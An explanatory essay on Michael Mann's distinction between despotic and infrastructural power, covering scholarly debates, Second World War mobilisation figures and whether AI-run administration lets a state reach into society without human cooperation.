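# Despotic and infrastructural power: does AI let a state reach deep into society without society's cooperation?

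## What did Mann mean by despotic and infrastructural power?

Despotic power and infrastructural power are terms from political sociology for two ways a state can be strong. Despotic power is the range of actions a state elite can take without routine, institutionalised negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the capacity of a state to penetrate society and carry out its decisions across its territory. A ruler who can jail any critic without a trial has great despotic power. A government whose tax office knows what nearly every resident earned last year has great infrastructural power, though its leaders may be unable to jail a critic.

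Michael Mann, a British historical sociologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, introduced the terms in a 1984 essay. He reworked them in *The Sources of Social Power*, his four-volume history of power from the Neolithic to the present. Mann told Phenomenal World (2022), an online magazine, that the distinction is probably the most cited idea in his work.

States have always relied on many people, such as clerks, village headmen and employers, to reach into society, and those people could deliberately work slowly. Artificial intelligence (AI) may be able to do much of their work. If it can, a state might reach as far as before while depending on far fewer people. Mann's distinction between despotic and infrastructural power has a new use here, because judging that possibility requires some care about which kind of power is growing.

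### The Red Queen's problem

In *The autonomous power of the state*, Mann (1984) argued against theories that reduce the state to something else and so leave the people who run it without much power of their own. As he read them, Marxists, liberals and functionalists (who explain institutions by the needs they serve) all treated the state as an arena in which classes and interest groups fight. An older, mostly German tradition treated it as physical force.

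Mann adopted most of Max Weber's definition of the state. A state is a distinct set of institutions and staff, with a centre from which political relations radiate across a bounded territory. Only the state can make binding rules within that territory. Weber also gave the state a monopoly of physical violence, but Mann drops this because he thinks armies and states are often organised differently. He calls the people at the higher levels of state institutions the state elite. By civil society he means all power groups based outside the state, including classes, firms, churches and movements.

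Mann illustrates despotic power with the Red Queen, who can shout "off with his head" and have her whim gratified at once, without consulting a court or parliament. (In Lewis Carroll, the line belongs to the Queen of Hearts.) His real examples are the Chinese emperor, who as Son of Heaven "owned" the whole of China; the Roman emperor, whose powers were in principle unlimited outside a few matters that the Senate nominally controlled; and the Soviet party elite of Mann's own day.

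The Queen's order works, however, only "provided the person is at hand". To behead a man in a distant province, she needs somebody who knows his name and where to find him, a messenger, a local officer willing to arrest him, and a road to bring him back. Infrastructural power refers to these logistics, which are separate from how absolute her authority is.

Industrial states have mostly solved the Red Queen's problem of reaching her subjects. Mann lists what a Western government could do by 1984: assess and tax income and wealth at source, store and instantly recall a mass of information about everyone, enforce its will within the day almost anywhere in its territory, and provide most people's subsistence through public jobs, pensions and family allowances. A modern Red Queen's subjects would have no hiding place from Alaska to Florida. He stresses that the state taxes people without their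 consent or that of their neighbours and kin, which no state could do before about 1850. This example is slightly weaker than he suggests, because employers usually deduct the tax. The state no longer needs the cooperation of the taxpayer's neighbours partly because it relies on the taxpayer's employer.

Yet the leaders of these states lack the Red Queen's power. Voters can remove most of them, financiers and the law constrain them, and if they openly began to expropriate or kill their opponents, people would call it a coup. Permanent officials are no freer to change the fundamental rules, unless a powerful social movement backs them. Mann therefore calls the capitalist democracies "despotically weak" and "infrastructurally strong".

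Mann (1977), in *States, Ancient and Modern*, had argued that the state played a substantially autonomous role before industrial capitalism and that its autonomy became negligible afterwards. This seems to conflict with the common complaint that modern government is everywhere. Distinguishing despotic from infrastructural power let him accept both observations. Elites had not regained their freedom from society, but the state apparatus they headed had come to touch almost everything people do.

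### Four types of state

Crossing the two dimensions gives four types of state, which Mann sets out in a two-by-two table. The examples are his.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal (medieval European states) | Bureaucratic (contemporary capitalist democracies) |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial (Akkad, Egypt, Assyria, Persia, Rome) | Authoritarian (Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union tend towards it) |

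The feudal state is weak in both despotic and infrastructural power. A medieval king governed largely indirectly, through infrastructure that magnates, clerics and towns provided by contract and kept under their own control. Mann puts the revenue of even the strongest twelfth-century states at less than 2 per cent of national product, though he admits that nobody can really measure it. These states had no regular taxes, could call out at most 10,000 to 20,000 men, sometimes for only thirty days, and settled only a small proportion of the disputes among their subjects.

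An imperial state, the type the Red Queen rules, has its own governing agents, and its ruler need not routinely bargain with anyone. But those agents can do little to penetrate and coordinate society without help from other power groups.

Mann hesitated over the word "bureaucratic" because of its bad associations. He kept it because a bureaucracy can organise a great deal but cannot set its own goals. Groups in civil society control a bureaucratic state, which can enforce their decisions throughout its territory. He thought that the future state most radicals and socialists hoped for would also be bureaucratic, like the capitalist democracies they wanted to replace.

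In the authoritarian state, competing groups cannot evade the state's reach and have no base separate from it. All significant social power has to pass through the state's chain of command. Interest groups still compete, but for direct control of the state, whereas in a capitalist democracy much of the struggle between workers and employers, for instance, takes place outside the state.

Mann warns that these are ideal types, simplified models that real cases resemble more or less closely. He is careful to say that medieval and ancient states "approximated" to their types, while the two twentieth-century dictatorships only "tend towards" theirs. The warning matters most for the authoritarian type, which is high in both kinds of power. Two independent dimensions always produce such a category on paper, whether or not any government belongs in it.

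### Why one kind of power can grow without the other

Applying the table to history, Mann finds that infrastructural power has grown over the long run in both agrarian and industrial societies, and that industrialisation greatly increased it. Despotic power has risen and fallen with no overall direction. There were non-despotic states among the early city-states of Mesopotamia, in Phoenicia, Greece and Rome, and among medieval republics, and there are non-despotic states today.

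Western Europe is Mann's fullest example of infrastructural power growing without despotic power. From the thirteenth century onward, armies came to need permanent command and specialised infantry, cavalry and artillery, and only states centred on a territory could keep up the supply of men and money. Capitalist property-owners turned to the same states for protection abroad and more elaborate law at home. These demands led to regular taxation, permanent administration and a monopoly of law-making. Several monarchs tried to turn these gains into absolute rule and failed, because the changes had also strengthened the property-owners. Mann concludes that Western states were despotically weak in the twelfth century and remained so in the twentieth, though their infrastructural power had grown enormously.

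Rome and China had the reverse combination. Their emperors claimed nearly everything, but a despotic state without strong infrastructure can do little more than claim its territory. Both empires built walls, which Mann thinks served as much to keep subjects in as to keep outsiders out. The walls' success was limited and precarious.

Despotic and infrastructural power can move in opposite directions at the same time. When Mann wrote in 1984, several advanced capitalist states had fully established universal suffrage only about forty years earlier, and women and ethnic minorities were still gaining basic political rights. Over the same decades, as citizens gained more control over the state elite, those states extended their reach into everyday life and their control over citizens.

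Mann does expect one connection between the two kinds of power. The more infrastructural power a state has, the more binding rules it makes, and the more likely it is to hold despotic power over individuals, "and perhaps also over marginal, minority groups". His definition of despotic power as power used without routine negotiation explains why. A large bank or an employers' federation negotiates with ministries all the time, but a single person whom an office has found ineligible for a benefit or for citizenship has nobody to negotiate with. Mann mentions such decisions, which politicians and officials take in secret, as a qualification to his claim that bureaucrats have little autonomous power. All infrastructurally powerful states, including democracies, are therefore strong against individuals and weak groups, though democracies are feeble against dominant groups.

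He claims only that this is likely, and he offers no measurement to support it. It is plausible, though, and it complicates the table. A country can be in the bureaucratic box because its business associations and unions bargain with the government, while a poor claimant there faces something much closer to the Red Queen. By this reasoning, any technology that lets a state apply many more rules to individuals would add to its despotic power over people at the bottom of society without changing the position of groups at the top.

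### How states come by their power

Mann agrees with the theories he opposed that the state is an arena. He argues that the state is essentially a place, and that this is the source of its autonomous power. His argument has three steps.

Mann first argues that societies need states, and that only simple ones have done without them for long. Custom fails in new situations, bargaining over everything is inefficient, and force alone does not last, so strangers who live together need some enforceable rules that they normally take for granted. Because people need the work of the state's personnel, those personnel have leverage that they may use for their own ends.

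Mann next argues that states do many jobs, each serving a different constituency. He names four especially persistent ones, which are keeping internal order, waging defensive and aggressive war, maintaining communications (roads, coinage, message systems), and redistributing resources between regions, classes and age groups. An elite that serves several groups can play them off against one another. Louis Bonaparte did this with the factions of French capital, the peasantry and the workers. The Prussian state used a declining class of landlords to hold on to autocratic power while the middle and working classes were too timid to take it. But Mann notes that a ruthless committee chairperson can do the same, so the state must have some further source of power.

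The state differs from other organisations in being territorially centralised. General Motors controls the assembly of cars and some of the life-chances of its workers, shareholders and customers, wherever they live, but it does not rule the territory around Detroit. Religions spread along networks of believers and across borders. A feudal lord who held a territory and dispensed justice in it had in effect become a small state. Only the state extends its resources with authority from a centre to a fixed boundary. The groups that set up a state can monitor it, but they cannot do its job without changing their own organisation, so they entrust it with resources that they can never fully recover.

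Mann draws two hypotheses from this, which he summarises as "First function, then exploitation". The state gains infrastructural power by providing centralised services that are useful at a given time and place and that other groups cannot provide for themselves. It gains despotic power because those groups cannot control the services once they exist.

Evidence for the useful stage is fairly easy to find. Early storehouses pooled the harvests of different ecological zones, Rome's disciplined army enriched more people than just the emperor, and late industrialisers such as Prussia, Japan and Russia used state finance and tariffs to catch up with their rivals.

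Mann admits that it is harder to show how society then loses control. The anthropologist Pierre Clastres had found that stateless societies take great precautions to stop war leaders from becoming permanent oppressors. Mann's clearest cases are conquest states, where the victors' central command kept control of new resources and used them to force more labour out of mines, plantations and irrigated fields. He calls this "compulsory co-operation", a phrase he borrows from Herbert Spencer. The coercion raised output and many people gained from it, so no powerful group wanted to get rid of the state that was also oppressing them.

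These cases are agrarian. Mann writes at the outset that he is bolder about agrarian societies than industrial ones, and he calls the central questions about the modern West and the Soviet Union unsolved. His theory leaves open whether an elite can permanently keep the power that an advanced infrastructure gives it.

It is more definite about means. Mann gives four logistical techniques that have helped states to penetrate social life:

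- a division of labour among the state's activities under central coordination, as when an army with separate infantry, cavalry and artillery beats one that mixes them up;
- literacy, which lets agents carry fixed messages across the territory and lets the state codify and store legal responsibilities;
- coinage, weights and measures, which allow people to exchange goods under the state's ultimate guarantee of value;
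- fast communication and transport, through better roads, ships and the telegraph.

All four techniques are things whole societies learn to do, and they pass back and forth between governments and everyone else. None belongs to the state by nature, so a better technique does not by itself shift the balance between the two. The techniques also all make human agents more effective without replacing them, a feature that became conspicuous only later. A register stores the names of taxpayers, but a clerk has to consult it, and the telegraph delivers an order that somebody at the other end must still be willing to obey.

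### Power over society and power through it

In 1984 Mann described infrastructural power mostly as running outward from the centre. In the second volume of his history, which covers 1760 to 1914, he describes it as also running back towards the centre. Schroeder, in his *Introduction* to *An Anatomy of Power*, a collection of critical essays on Mann, summarises the later formulation: despotic power is power "over" society, and infrastructural power is power "through" society. He writes that infrastructural power reaches "not just downward but upward".

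The routes by which the state enters society also let individuals and organised groups enter the state's own institutions, according to the account of Mann's second volume in *State, Space, and the Sources of Social Power* (Neep, 2013). For example, a national school system lets a ministry decide what children in a remote village will learn. It also employs teachers who can strike, gives parents a place to meet, and sends out inspectors who report local grievances to the capital. None of these people could put pressure on the ministry so easily before the school existed.

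A state that works in this way is hard to picture as a single actor with one will. In *The sources of social power*, Mann (1993) says that states "crystallize" in different forms depending on the task and the constituencies pressing on them, so one state may be capitalist in some of its dealings and militarist in others. In the preface to the 2012 edition, he writes that political power in this period was more "power through people" than "power over people". These phrases correspond to a general contrast in his theory between collective power, which people gain by acting together, and distributive power, which one party holds at another's expense.

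Mann's figures for five Western states fit the idea of states working through others. These states' infrastructural power over their territories grew, yet state spending was no larger a share of the economy in 1914 than at the start of the period. Much of the added reach probably came from better connections with people and organisations that the state did not pay for, though the spending totals alone cannot prove this. Schroeder adds that states gained infrastructural strength while becoming more democratic, by bringing citizens and classes inside their institutions.

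This differs from the original essay mainly in emphasis. Neep thinks the early work suggested a zero-sum contest between state and society, which the second volume corrected, but also that commentators may overstate the break. The essay supports him on the continuity, since Mann had already written there that a state with great infrastructural power might be "a mere instrument of forces within civil society". The second volume explains how those forces enter the state.

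The later version also makes the distinction relevant to AI. If a state reaches into society through the same channels that make it dependent on society, extending its reach exposes it to more pressure from below, whether its rulers like it or not. This holds only as long as those channels consist of people who can resist.

### Five kinds of cooperation

Cooperation here means the work, information and compliance that people outside the ruling elite supply and could withhold. It can be forced, which Spencer called "compulsory co-operation". A conscript who marches under threat of punishment is still cooperating, because conscripts can desert. Mann does not list the groups a state depends on, but five groups supply most of what the Red Queen would need.

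The people nearest to her are officials, such as the tax inspectors, police officers, judges and soldiers who carry out orders. The state pays them, but they are outside the ruling elite, and they can refuse an order, delay it, or carry it out badly. Beyond them are local intermediaries such as landlords, chiefs, clergy and party bosses, who have their own standing in a place and govern it on the centre's behalf. Ruling through such intermediaries, who keep some authority of their own, is called indirect rule. Mann holds that even the most pretentious despots of the ancient world in practice ruled through local notables.

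Informers, such as neighbours, workmates and caretakers, supply the authorities with knowledge of things no official saw, but they can keep quiet or lie. Service users supply effort. A vaccination campaign needs parents to bring their children, a school needs pupils to do the work, and a pension office needs claimants to fill in the form correctly. Social scientists call this co-production, the making of a public service partly by the people who use it. Firms supply money, records and equipment. Employers deduct taxes, banks report transactions, telephone companies keep logs, and contractors build the systems that ministries run on.

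A state can do without one of these groups by relying more on another. Modern tax offices, for example, get information from employers that they once got from neighbours. If a state depends less on its officials, that is therefore only weak evidence that it depends less on the five groups overall, and each group needs to be examined separately.

AI-run administration is government in which AI systems gather information, decide cases or carry out decisions with few or no officials involved. The term doesn't cover a civil servant who drafts letters with a chatbot. A system that reads bank records, works out what each person owes and takes the money from their account does all three tasks, but many arrangements would do only one. For example, a camera network that recognises a wanted man's face replaces the people who used to watch the street, but a police officer must still be willing to arrest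 him.

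## Does infrastructural power belong to the state or to its relation with society?

A camera network that identifies a wanted man without his neighbours' help adds to what a government can do. Whether it adds to the government's infrastructural power depends on what the term means, and scholars disagree about that. Some treat infrastructural power as something the state has, like an army or a treasury. Others think it consists of the ties between a state and the groups it governs, so a government that cut those ties would lose some of its infrastructural power even if it had good cameras.

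Both sides can cite Mann. His 1984 definition treats infrastructural power as a capacity of the state, while his 1993 volume describes it as power that works through society and lets society push back. The debate continues, and *Infrastructural Power and the State in the Age of Geoeconomic Competition* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of Social Theory*, argues that the concept needs re-evaluating.

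### Capabilities, reach and effects

Hillel Soifer (2008), in *State Infrastructural Power*, found that political scientists use the term "infrastructural power" for three things: the capabilities of the central state, the reach of its institutions across its territory, and its effects on society. He derives all three from Mann's definitions and thinks each is useful, provided researchers know which one they are studying.

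Capabilities are what the central government can use to control society, so each country gets a single score. Soifer and Miguel Centeno, a sociologist who works on Latin American states, have both used the census as a measure, because counting its people gives a government information it needs to control them. Researchers using this approach can mistake a resource for the capability itself. A government can be rich from oil and still know little about who lives in its second city. Soifer advises deciding which capability matters for the question before choosing the resource that best indicates it.

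A state's reach varies within its territory, and researchers can measure it district by district by looking at police presence, school inspection or tax collection. A national average hides this variation. Peru's capital is full of ministries, but the political scientist Deborah Yashar argues that the Peruvian state has never effectively controlled the Amazon. Soifer also warns against assuming that a state strong in one line of work is strong in all of them. A state may tax efficiently and police badly, and scholars who merge the two scores cannot describe it precisely.

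Effects are the changes a state brings about in people's lives, and they can lag far behind its institutions. France had a strong central government early, but the historian Eugen Weber argued in *Peasants into Frenchmen* that many villagers did not come to think of themselves as French until the late nineteenth century. Soifer sees no contradiction, because histories of the early French state and Weber's book describe different aspects of power. Findings about effects also depend on which relationships the researcher studies. Mary Kay Vaughan studied how Mexican teachers in the 1930s dealt with their communities, while Matthias vom Hau studied how teachers dealt with the education ministry. He found the state more successful in some of its educational aims than Vaughan had.

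Measuring state power by its effects risks circular reasoning. Lindvall and Teorell (2016), in *State Capacity as Power*, complain that many studies infer a strong state from high tax compliance or low violence, which makes it almost meaningless to then explain the compliance or the peace by the state's strength. Violence is an especially bad indicator. Lindvall and Teorell think the most capable modern states command so many resources that they "rarely need to bare their teeth", but a district may be quiet either because the police know everybody or because no official has visited for years. A massacre may be the work of a well-informed army, or of one that kills farmers along with rebels because it cannot tell them apart.

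James Fearon and David Laitin's well-known study of civil war uses income per head to measure state strength. Soifer objects that this measure captures none of his three aspects of infrastructural power.

In a footnote, Soifer suggests how the aspects might fit together. If researchers could put numbers on them, then

infrastructural power = state capabilities × spatial reach × effects on society.

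Multiplying capabilities, reach and effects makes each a necessary condition. A state that scores 0.9 for capabilities, 0.9 for reach and 0 for effects has no infrastructural power, whereas adding the scores would rank it above a state with 0.5 on all three. Soifer admits an inconsistency, since capabilities and reach exist before the state acts and effects appear only afterwards. He attributes this to the difficulty of measurement, but that may not be the only problem. What a state achieves depends partly on how people respond, so including effects brings society into a formula that otherwise describes only the state.

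### Power as a relation

Scholars who take the relational view begin with that response. They look for organisational entwining, the lasting ties between state bodies and social organisations through which a government carries out its policies. Suppose an agriculture ministry wants to stamp out a cattle disease. The farmers' cooperatives know whose herds are sick, and the ministry has the money to compensate farmers for slaughtered animals, so either side could wreck the scheme. Similarly, a ministry that wants manufacturers to enter a new industry has to learn from them what they could really make, and they will want credit or tariffs in return. On the relational view, the ministry's power to change anything lies in these arrangements, not in the ministry alone.

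Much of the evidence comes from the state-in-society approach. *State-in-Society 2.0* (Yuhua Wang, 2021) traces it to scholars who worked on newly independent countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. Many of these countries had a well-staffed bureaucracy in the capital, while chiefs, clans and tribes still dominated the remote areas. Joel Migdal wrote that studying such places from the state's side was like "looking at a mousetrap without at all understanding the mouse". In his account, the state competes with families, neighbourhood groups, foreign companies and other organisations to set the rules, and it wins only if it best serves people's "strategies of survival". Vivienne Shue similarly argued that gentry families in imperial China divided the countryside like a honeycomb, which limited how far the state could reach into it.

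These studies show that social groups can keep a state out. It takes a further step to say that a strong state's reach consists of its ties to such groups, and Wang's own proposal goes some way towards it. He thinks scholars separate state and society too sharply, since national elites come from clans, tribes and ethnic groups, and local notables often do the state's work. What matters in his model is the shape of the network that links the national elite to local groups:

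- In a star network, members of the elite have ties across the whole country and to one another. They want a strong central state, because it is the cheapest way to protect relatives and clients scattered over a large area. Wang's example is Tang China (618–907), which several hundred intermarried noble clans ruled.
- In a bowtie network, each member of the elite has ties to only one region. Such people prefer a state of moderate strength and keep defence and public works in local hands, as lineage organisations did in China from the tenth century to the Opium Wars.
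- In a ring network, the elite has lost its local ties. Local groups run their own affairs and the state comes close to collapse, as in China after the Opium Wars.

A united elite with widespread connections can also overthrow the ruler. A divided elite is easier to dominate but leaves him with a weaker state. A ruler who chooses safety therefore "trades infrastructural power for despotic power", in Wang's words. If this is right, a state's reach into society depends on people who can constrain its ruler. Wang calls the framework preliminary, though. His cases are mostly premodern, and he leaves the more complicated social ties of modern states to later research.

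Some history is awkward for the relational view. David Stasavage argues in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020) that European rulers after the fall of Rome governed through councils partly because they had no bureaucracy that could find out what people were producing. They had to ask those who knew, and share power in return. China's rulers had a capable bureaucracy very early and raised revenue without councils. Stasavage thinks the order is decisive. If the bureaucracy comes first, the ruler has little need of an assembly. If the assembly comes first, its members get used to acting together and may be able to restrain the ruler even after a bureaucracy develops. China's rulers still depended on their officials, but having another source of information let them avoid one sort of bargain with society, and this strengthened their state.

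### Power as a possession

An earlier draft of *State Capacity as Power* points out that Mann's 1984 essay never explicitly defines power, and that the first volume of his history offers only a brief reference to Weber. The political scientists Lindvall and Teorell fill the gap with Robert Dahl's definition, that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Here A is the state and B is society or some of its members.

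Building on this and on Mann's concept of infrastructural power, they define state capacity as the strength of the causal link between a policy, *p*, and the outcome the government intends, *y*. If two governments adopt the same policy for the same purpose, the one with more capacity is more likely to succeed. Resources, *r*, strengthen the link. The three most important are revenue, the skill of the state's staff, and information about the territory and its people.

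Taxation shows how *r* works. Some citizens would rather evade (~*y*) than pay (*y*). A government can reward those who pay, persuade people that they ought to, or punish those who do not. Punishment works when

*u*(*y*) > *u*(~*y*) − *u*(punishment),

where *u* is the value a citizen puts on each thing. Suppose that evading saves a shopkeeper 100 euros and the fine is 500. If the tax office catches one evader in ten, her expected fine is 50 euros and she evades. If better records let it catch three in ten, the expected fine is 150 and she pays. The law, the fine and the shopkeeper are the same as before, and the state has gained only information.

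Since nobody can observe a causal link directly, Lindvall and Teorell recommend measuring the three resources and multiplying them, as economists do with inputs to production. They say the total should depend mainly on the weakest resource. A government with plenty of money but no knowledge of its country, for example, will spend the money badly. Multiplication does not quite achieve this, because doubling a state's information doubles the product whether information was its scarcest resource or its most plentiful. Taking the lowest of the three scores would make the weakest resource decisive. If a government buys excellent surveillance but has too few competent officials to act on it, multiplying the scores would rate it as much stronger, while taking the lowest score would show no gain.

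Lindvall and Teorell also separate capacity from autonomy, which they consider close but not identical to Mann's despotic power. They draw capacity as an arrow from the state to society, and autonomy as the absence of an arrow from society to the state. In their diagram either arrow can change without the other, so a government could get better at changing people's behaviour while people's influence over it stayed the same or vanished. In Mann's later work, the state and society influence each other through the same channels, as they do in the village school.

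The two views also differ on consent. Lindvall and Teorell separate legitimacy, an inner motivation to obey, from capacity so that they can study how the two interact. For them, a citizen's paying a tax because she thinks it is fair is therefore weak evidence of the state's capacity. On the relational view it is strong evidence, because a state that has earned her trust can do things that a distrusted one cannot. Soifer finds it surprising that Mann neglected legitimacy, given how much of Mann's definition of the state comes from Weber.

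The idea that the state possesses infrastructural power suits research on dictatorships, which focuses on what rulers can do with the state. In *State Power and Staying Power*, for example, Slater and Fenner (2011) count registering citizens and extracting revenue among the "infrastructural mechanisms" that stabilise authoritarian regimes.

The South African city of Durban offers a test outside dictatorship. After apartheid, its local government ran a huge programme of public investment to close the gaps between racial groups. Census and municipal data from 1996 and 2001 show that the results differed greatly across the city. In the core, pro-growth coalitions influenced what the city built, and less changed than the government had hoped. On the periphery, where needs were enormous and pressure for quick delivery was strong, the city built hastily and badly. It did best in the buffer zones,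 the undeveloped land that had kept the racial groups apart. There it built public housing for poor Africans close to jobs and to white and Indian neighbourhoods, which had never happened in Durban before.

The city did this with few organisational ties to society. The governing party, the African National Congress, worked from the top down and had lost touch with social movements and civil society groups. In the core, outside interests did have influence, and they weakened the government's plan. So a state can carry out policy without partners, and close ties to powerful groups can reduce its reach as well as extend it. But the buffer land was undeveloped, so the city met few established interests there, and many of the new housing projects lacked schools and clinics. Teaching children, unlike building houses, also requires the cooperation of the people being served.

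### States that see through AI

AI bears on this dispute mainly because it changes how a state learns about people. In *Artificial intelligence and the state*, Törnberg, Söderström and colleagues (2025) compare AI with statistics, the tool governments have used to learn about their populations since the early nineteenth century. They expect states to shift from survey data to sensor data. A survey needs people to take part, while phones, cameras and online services record them continuously, often without their knowledge. One city health department piloted restaurant inspections guided by residents' Google searches for symptoms of food poisoning. Diners did not have to complain to the city, but it still needed the search data and inspectors to send.

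Törnberg and colleagues also expect governments to rely less on fixed rules and more on associations a model has learned from past cases. In Spain, for example, the public employment service uses AI to calculate unemployment benefits and to decide who gets an interview, a job offer or a training place. If a claimant asks why such a system made a decision, the only complete answer may be the numerical weights in a neural network.

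Their third shift, from variables to patterns, is the most relevant to Mann. A census category such as race is crude, but people can see it, dispute it and organise around it. A neural network may group people by an unnamed combination of features, and the people in a group have no way of finding one another. Törnberg and colleagues argue that such groupings cannot become the subject of politics as census categories can. If they are right, the state gains a finer view of society while society loses one of its means of pressing claims on the state.

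These are hypotheses about two ideal types, and Törnberg and colleagues expect statistics and AI to coexist. They also stress how slowly institutions change. Lisa Reutter found that laws, organisational structures, subject experts and existing data systems made AI hard to introduce in Norway's tax administration. So people inside the administration still had some say over what the technology could do.

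In Lindvall and Teorell's model, none of this requires a new concept. Sensors add information, a trained model does some of the work of skilled staff, and capacity rises as it would after a good census or a civil service reform. The relational view leads to a different judgement. Two countries might collect the same tax from similar people, one through employers, accountants and local officials, who can all delay or resist, and the other by reading every transaction and taking the money automatically. Both states reach equally far, but only the first works through people who can constrain it, so the second state's power isn't infrastructural in the relational sense. It isn't simply despotic either, because an elected parliament might still set the tax rate. It would be a form of power that Mann's table doesn't include, and it would need its own name.

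Mann's 1984 wording is still worth keeping for a practical reason. It uses "infrastructural power" for the capacity to penetrate society and carry out decisions, whoever helps. If the term meant power exercised with partners, the claim that AI can give a state infrastructural power without them would be false by definition, and no evidence, from tax offices or elsewhere, could count for or against it. Soifer and vom Hau, quoted by Lindvall and Teorell, describe infrastructural power as "the ability of the Red Queen to hunt down Alice". That description leaves open who helps the state and whether any of those helpers could let people escape its reach.

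## Has any state been both despotic and infrastructurally strong?

A state high in both despotic and infrastructural power could find anyone in its territory and execute them without consulting anybody. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union came closest, but Mann thought they probably gave up some reach into society in return for their despotic powers. His only evidence was that neither country mobilised its society as far in the Second World War as Britain did, although British ministers had to answer to Parliament.

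If despotic rule weakens a state's reach into society, a ruler who wants to reach further has a practical reason to share power. Frightened people hide things, and officials tell their superiors what they want to hear. A machine that did these people's work might make despotic rule less of a handicap. If despotic rule doesn't weaken the state's reach, dictators have been able to combine the two kinds of power all along, and AI changes less than it seems to.

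Mann later became more definite that a state can have both powers. In *Explaining the Rise of Interwar Authoritarianism and Fascism*, Mann (2012) says that having a substantial amount of both was distinctive to the authoritarian states of the twentieth century. He still ranks the democratic United States above the Soviet Union in infrastructural power.

### The test of war

Total war tests a state's reach fairly directly, because the government has to find millions of people, move them into uniform or arms factories, and take a large part of what everyone else produces. The economic historian Mark Harrison (1988), in *Resource mobilization for World War II*, put American, British, German and Soviet figures on a common basis. This took some care, because earlier writers had measured national income in different ways and had counted American supplies to the Allies twice. Harrison (1998), in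 *The economics of World War II*, added Italy and Japan. The workforce figures below come from the first study and the spending figures from the second.

| 1943 | Armed forces (% of workforce) | War industry (% of workforce) | Both (%) | Military spending (% of national income) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22.3 | 23.0 | 45.3 | 55 |
| United States | 16.4 | 19.0 | 35.4 | 42 |
| Germany | 23.4 | 14.2 | 37.6 | 70 |
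| Soviet Union | 23 | 31 | 54 | 61 |

Mann was right about labour in Germany but wrong about labour in the Soviet Union. Germany put a slightly larger share of its workers into uniform than Britain did, but the share working in war industry hardly changed from its 1939 level of 14.1 per cent. Between 1939 and 1943, female employment grew by 2.2 million in Britain and by only about 200,000 in Germany. The historian Richard Overy pointed out, though, that Germany had less room for growth. Women already made up 36 per cent of its workforce on the eve of war, and the British share never rose above 33 per cent. The war industry figure also leaves out German factories that switched from civilian to military goods.

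Both dictatorships outspent Britain. Harrison attributes Germany's odd combination of high spending and modest industrial mobilisation to the size of its armed forces, which absorbed money that might have equipped them. In 1943 Germany made about $1,200 of munitions for each person in uniform, and Britain made about $2,300. Conquered countries also paid for part of Germany's war. Net imports equalled about a sixth of Germany's national income in 1942 and 1943, and by 1944 some 7.5 million prisoners of war and forced labourers were working there. Harrison notes that the occupiers extracted 30 to 40 per cent of the wartime national product of France, the Netherlands and Norway, but much less from agrarian eastern Europe, a difference he attributes to economic development. The Germans extracted less in the east even though they ruled far more violently there.

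The German economy was also hard to direct under a dictator. Hitler gave overlapping powers to rivals. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, wanted central control of resources but could not extend it to labour, which was controlled by Fritz Sauckel, a protégé of Hitler's personal secretary. In 1988 Harrison thought that this left large reserves of factories, women workers and SS resources untouched. By 1998 he thought instead that the regime had squeezed civilians hard from early in the war, and that the slack was in the arms industry's wasteful use of resources. On this later view, the Nazi state found it easier to take things from households than to make its own agencies work together.

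Britain ran its war effort through committees during the Second World War. Parliament allowed ministers to direct workers into particular jobs. Sir John Anderson, whom the historian Angus Calder called a "tolerable substitute" for the computer, presided over a central system that rationed labour between the forces, the arms factories and everything else.

The Soviet record is the hardest to reconcile with Mann's remark. Between 1940 and 1942 the Soviet government moved 44 per cent of national product from civilian to military use, a larger shift than any other great power made in two years. Britain's largest two-year shift was 38 per cent. Poor countries under massive attack had usually collapsed, as Russia did in the First World War and China did after 1937.

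The percentages somewhat overstate the Soviet effort because national income collapsed. In Harrison's 1988 figures, Soviet national income fell from 117 in 1940 to 66 in 1942, taking 1937 as 100. Domestically financed war spending rose from 20 to 66 per cent of national income, or from about 23 to about 44 on the same index. The 1942 spending was only 37 per cent of 1940 income, and Britain did better than that. But it is much harder to take two-thirds of the income of a country that has just lost more than two-fifths of it than to take half from one whose income is growing.

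Other influences make it difficult to credit or blame the political system. *«Правда и неправда» Марка Харрисона*, a Russian critique of Harrison's work, concludes that economic circumstances affected the scale of mobilisation more than the political system did. Italy and Japan support this. Fascist Italy never spent more than 23 per cent of its income on the war, and Japan reached 76 per cent only in 1944, just before its economy collapsed. Harrison thinks both failed mainly because they lost their imports. Authoritarian governments were therefore at both the top and the bottom of the range, and the war figures show no sign that despotism generally reduced mobilisation.

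Mann could reply that he wrote of "social mobilization", which might include how willingly people took part. Harrison's figures cover workers and money, but don't show who volunteered and who was conscripted.

Harrison's account of how the Soviet Union survived offers some evidence about people's willingness to cooperate. Stalin's war cabinet gave its members dictatorial powers over particular industries, and this saved the arms factories by moving them east, out of the German army's way. But much of the evacuation went ahead on local initiative without Moscow's permission. Factories converted to war production in the first days, when the leadership gave little direction, because people knew what they had to do. Despotic power, exercised by decree, was useful for pushing through one urgent task but poor at balancing many. By the end of 1941 arms output had multiplied, but steel, coal, transport,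 housing and food were in chaos, and the government spent the next year restoring orderly, rule-bound administration.

### How the Soviet Union kept its agents

Mann argued that ancient despots rarely kept their gains for long because their own agents turned the new resources into private property. He asked whether this cycle ends when a state takes over the institutions of control that elsewhere belong to firms, churches and charities. The Soviet Union could control its provincial agents, and through them its provinces, in a way that no earlier state could. Its methods of communication, surveillance and accounting resembled those that capitalist companies had pioneered in the West. But rival groups, such as liberals, technocrats and the military and heavy-industry lobby, fought out their differences in the Praesidium, the top leadership body. Mann did not claim to know whether the Soviet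 state stood above society or was the place where society's strongest forces made compromises and imposed them on everyone else.

The Soviet state needed a very large number of people to keep its agents under control. By the mid-1980s the Communist Party had about 19 million members, roughly one Soviet adult in ten, and branches in workplaces across the country. Members passed instructions down and information up, and supervised the managers and officials around them. Without them, Moscow would have had few ways to check whether its orders were carried out or its statistics were accurate.

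Harrison's later book *Secret Leviathan* describes a weakness of Soviet rule that cannot be seen in wartime spending figures. He argues that Soviet leaders gave up some state capacity to preserve secrecy, which protected them from rivals and the public. Officials had to log, store, track and destroy secret papers under strict rules. The logs were also secret, so they needed logs of their own. People afraid of disclosing secrets withheld facts that their colleagues needed. If information is one of a capable state's main resources, as Lindvall and Teorell hold, a government that hides it from its own staff weakens itself.

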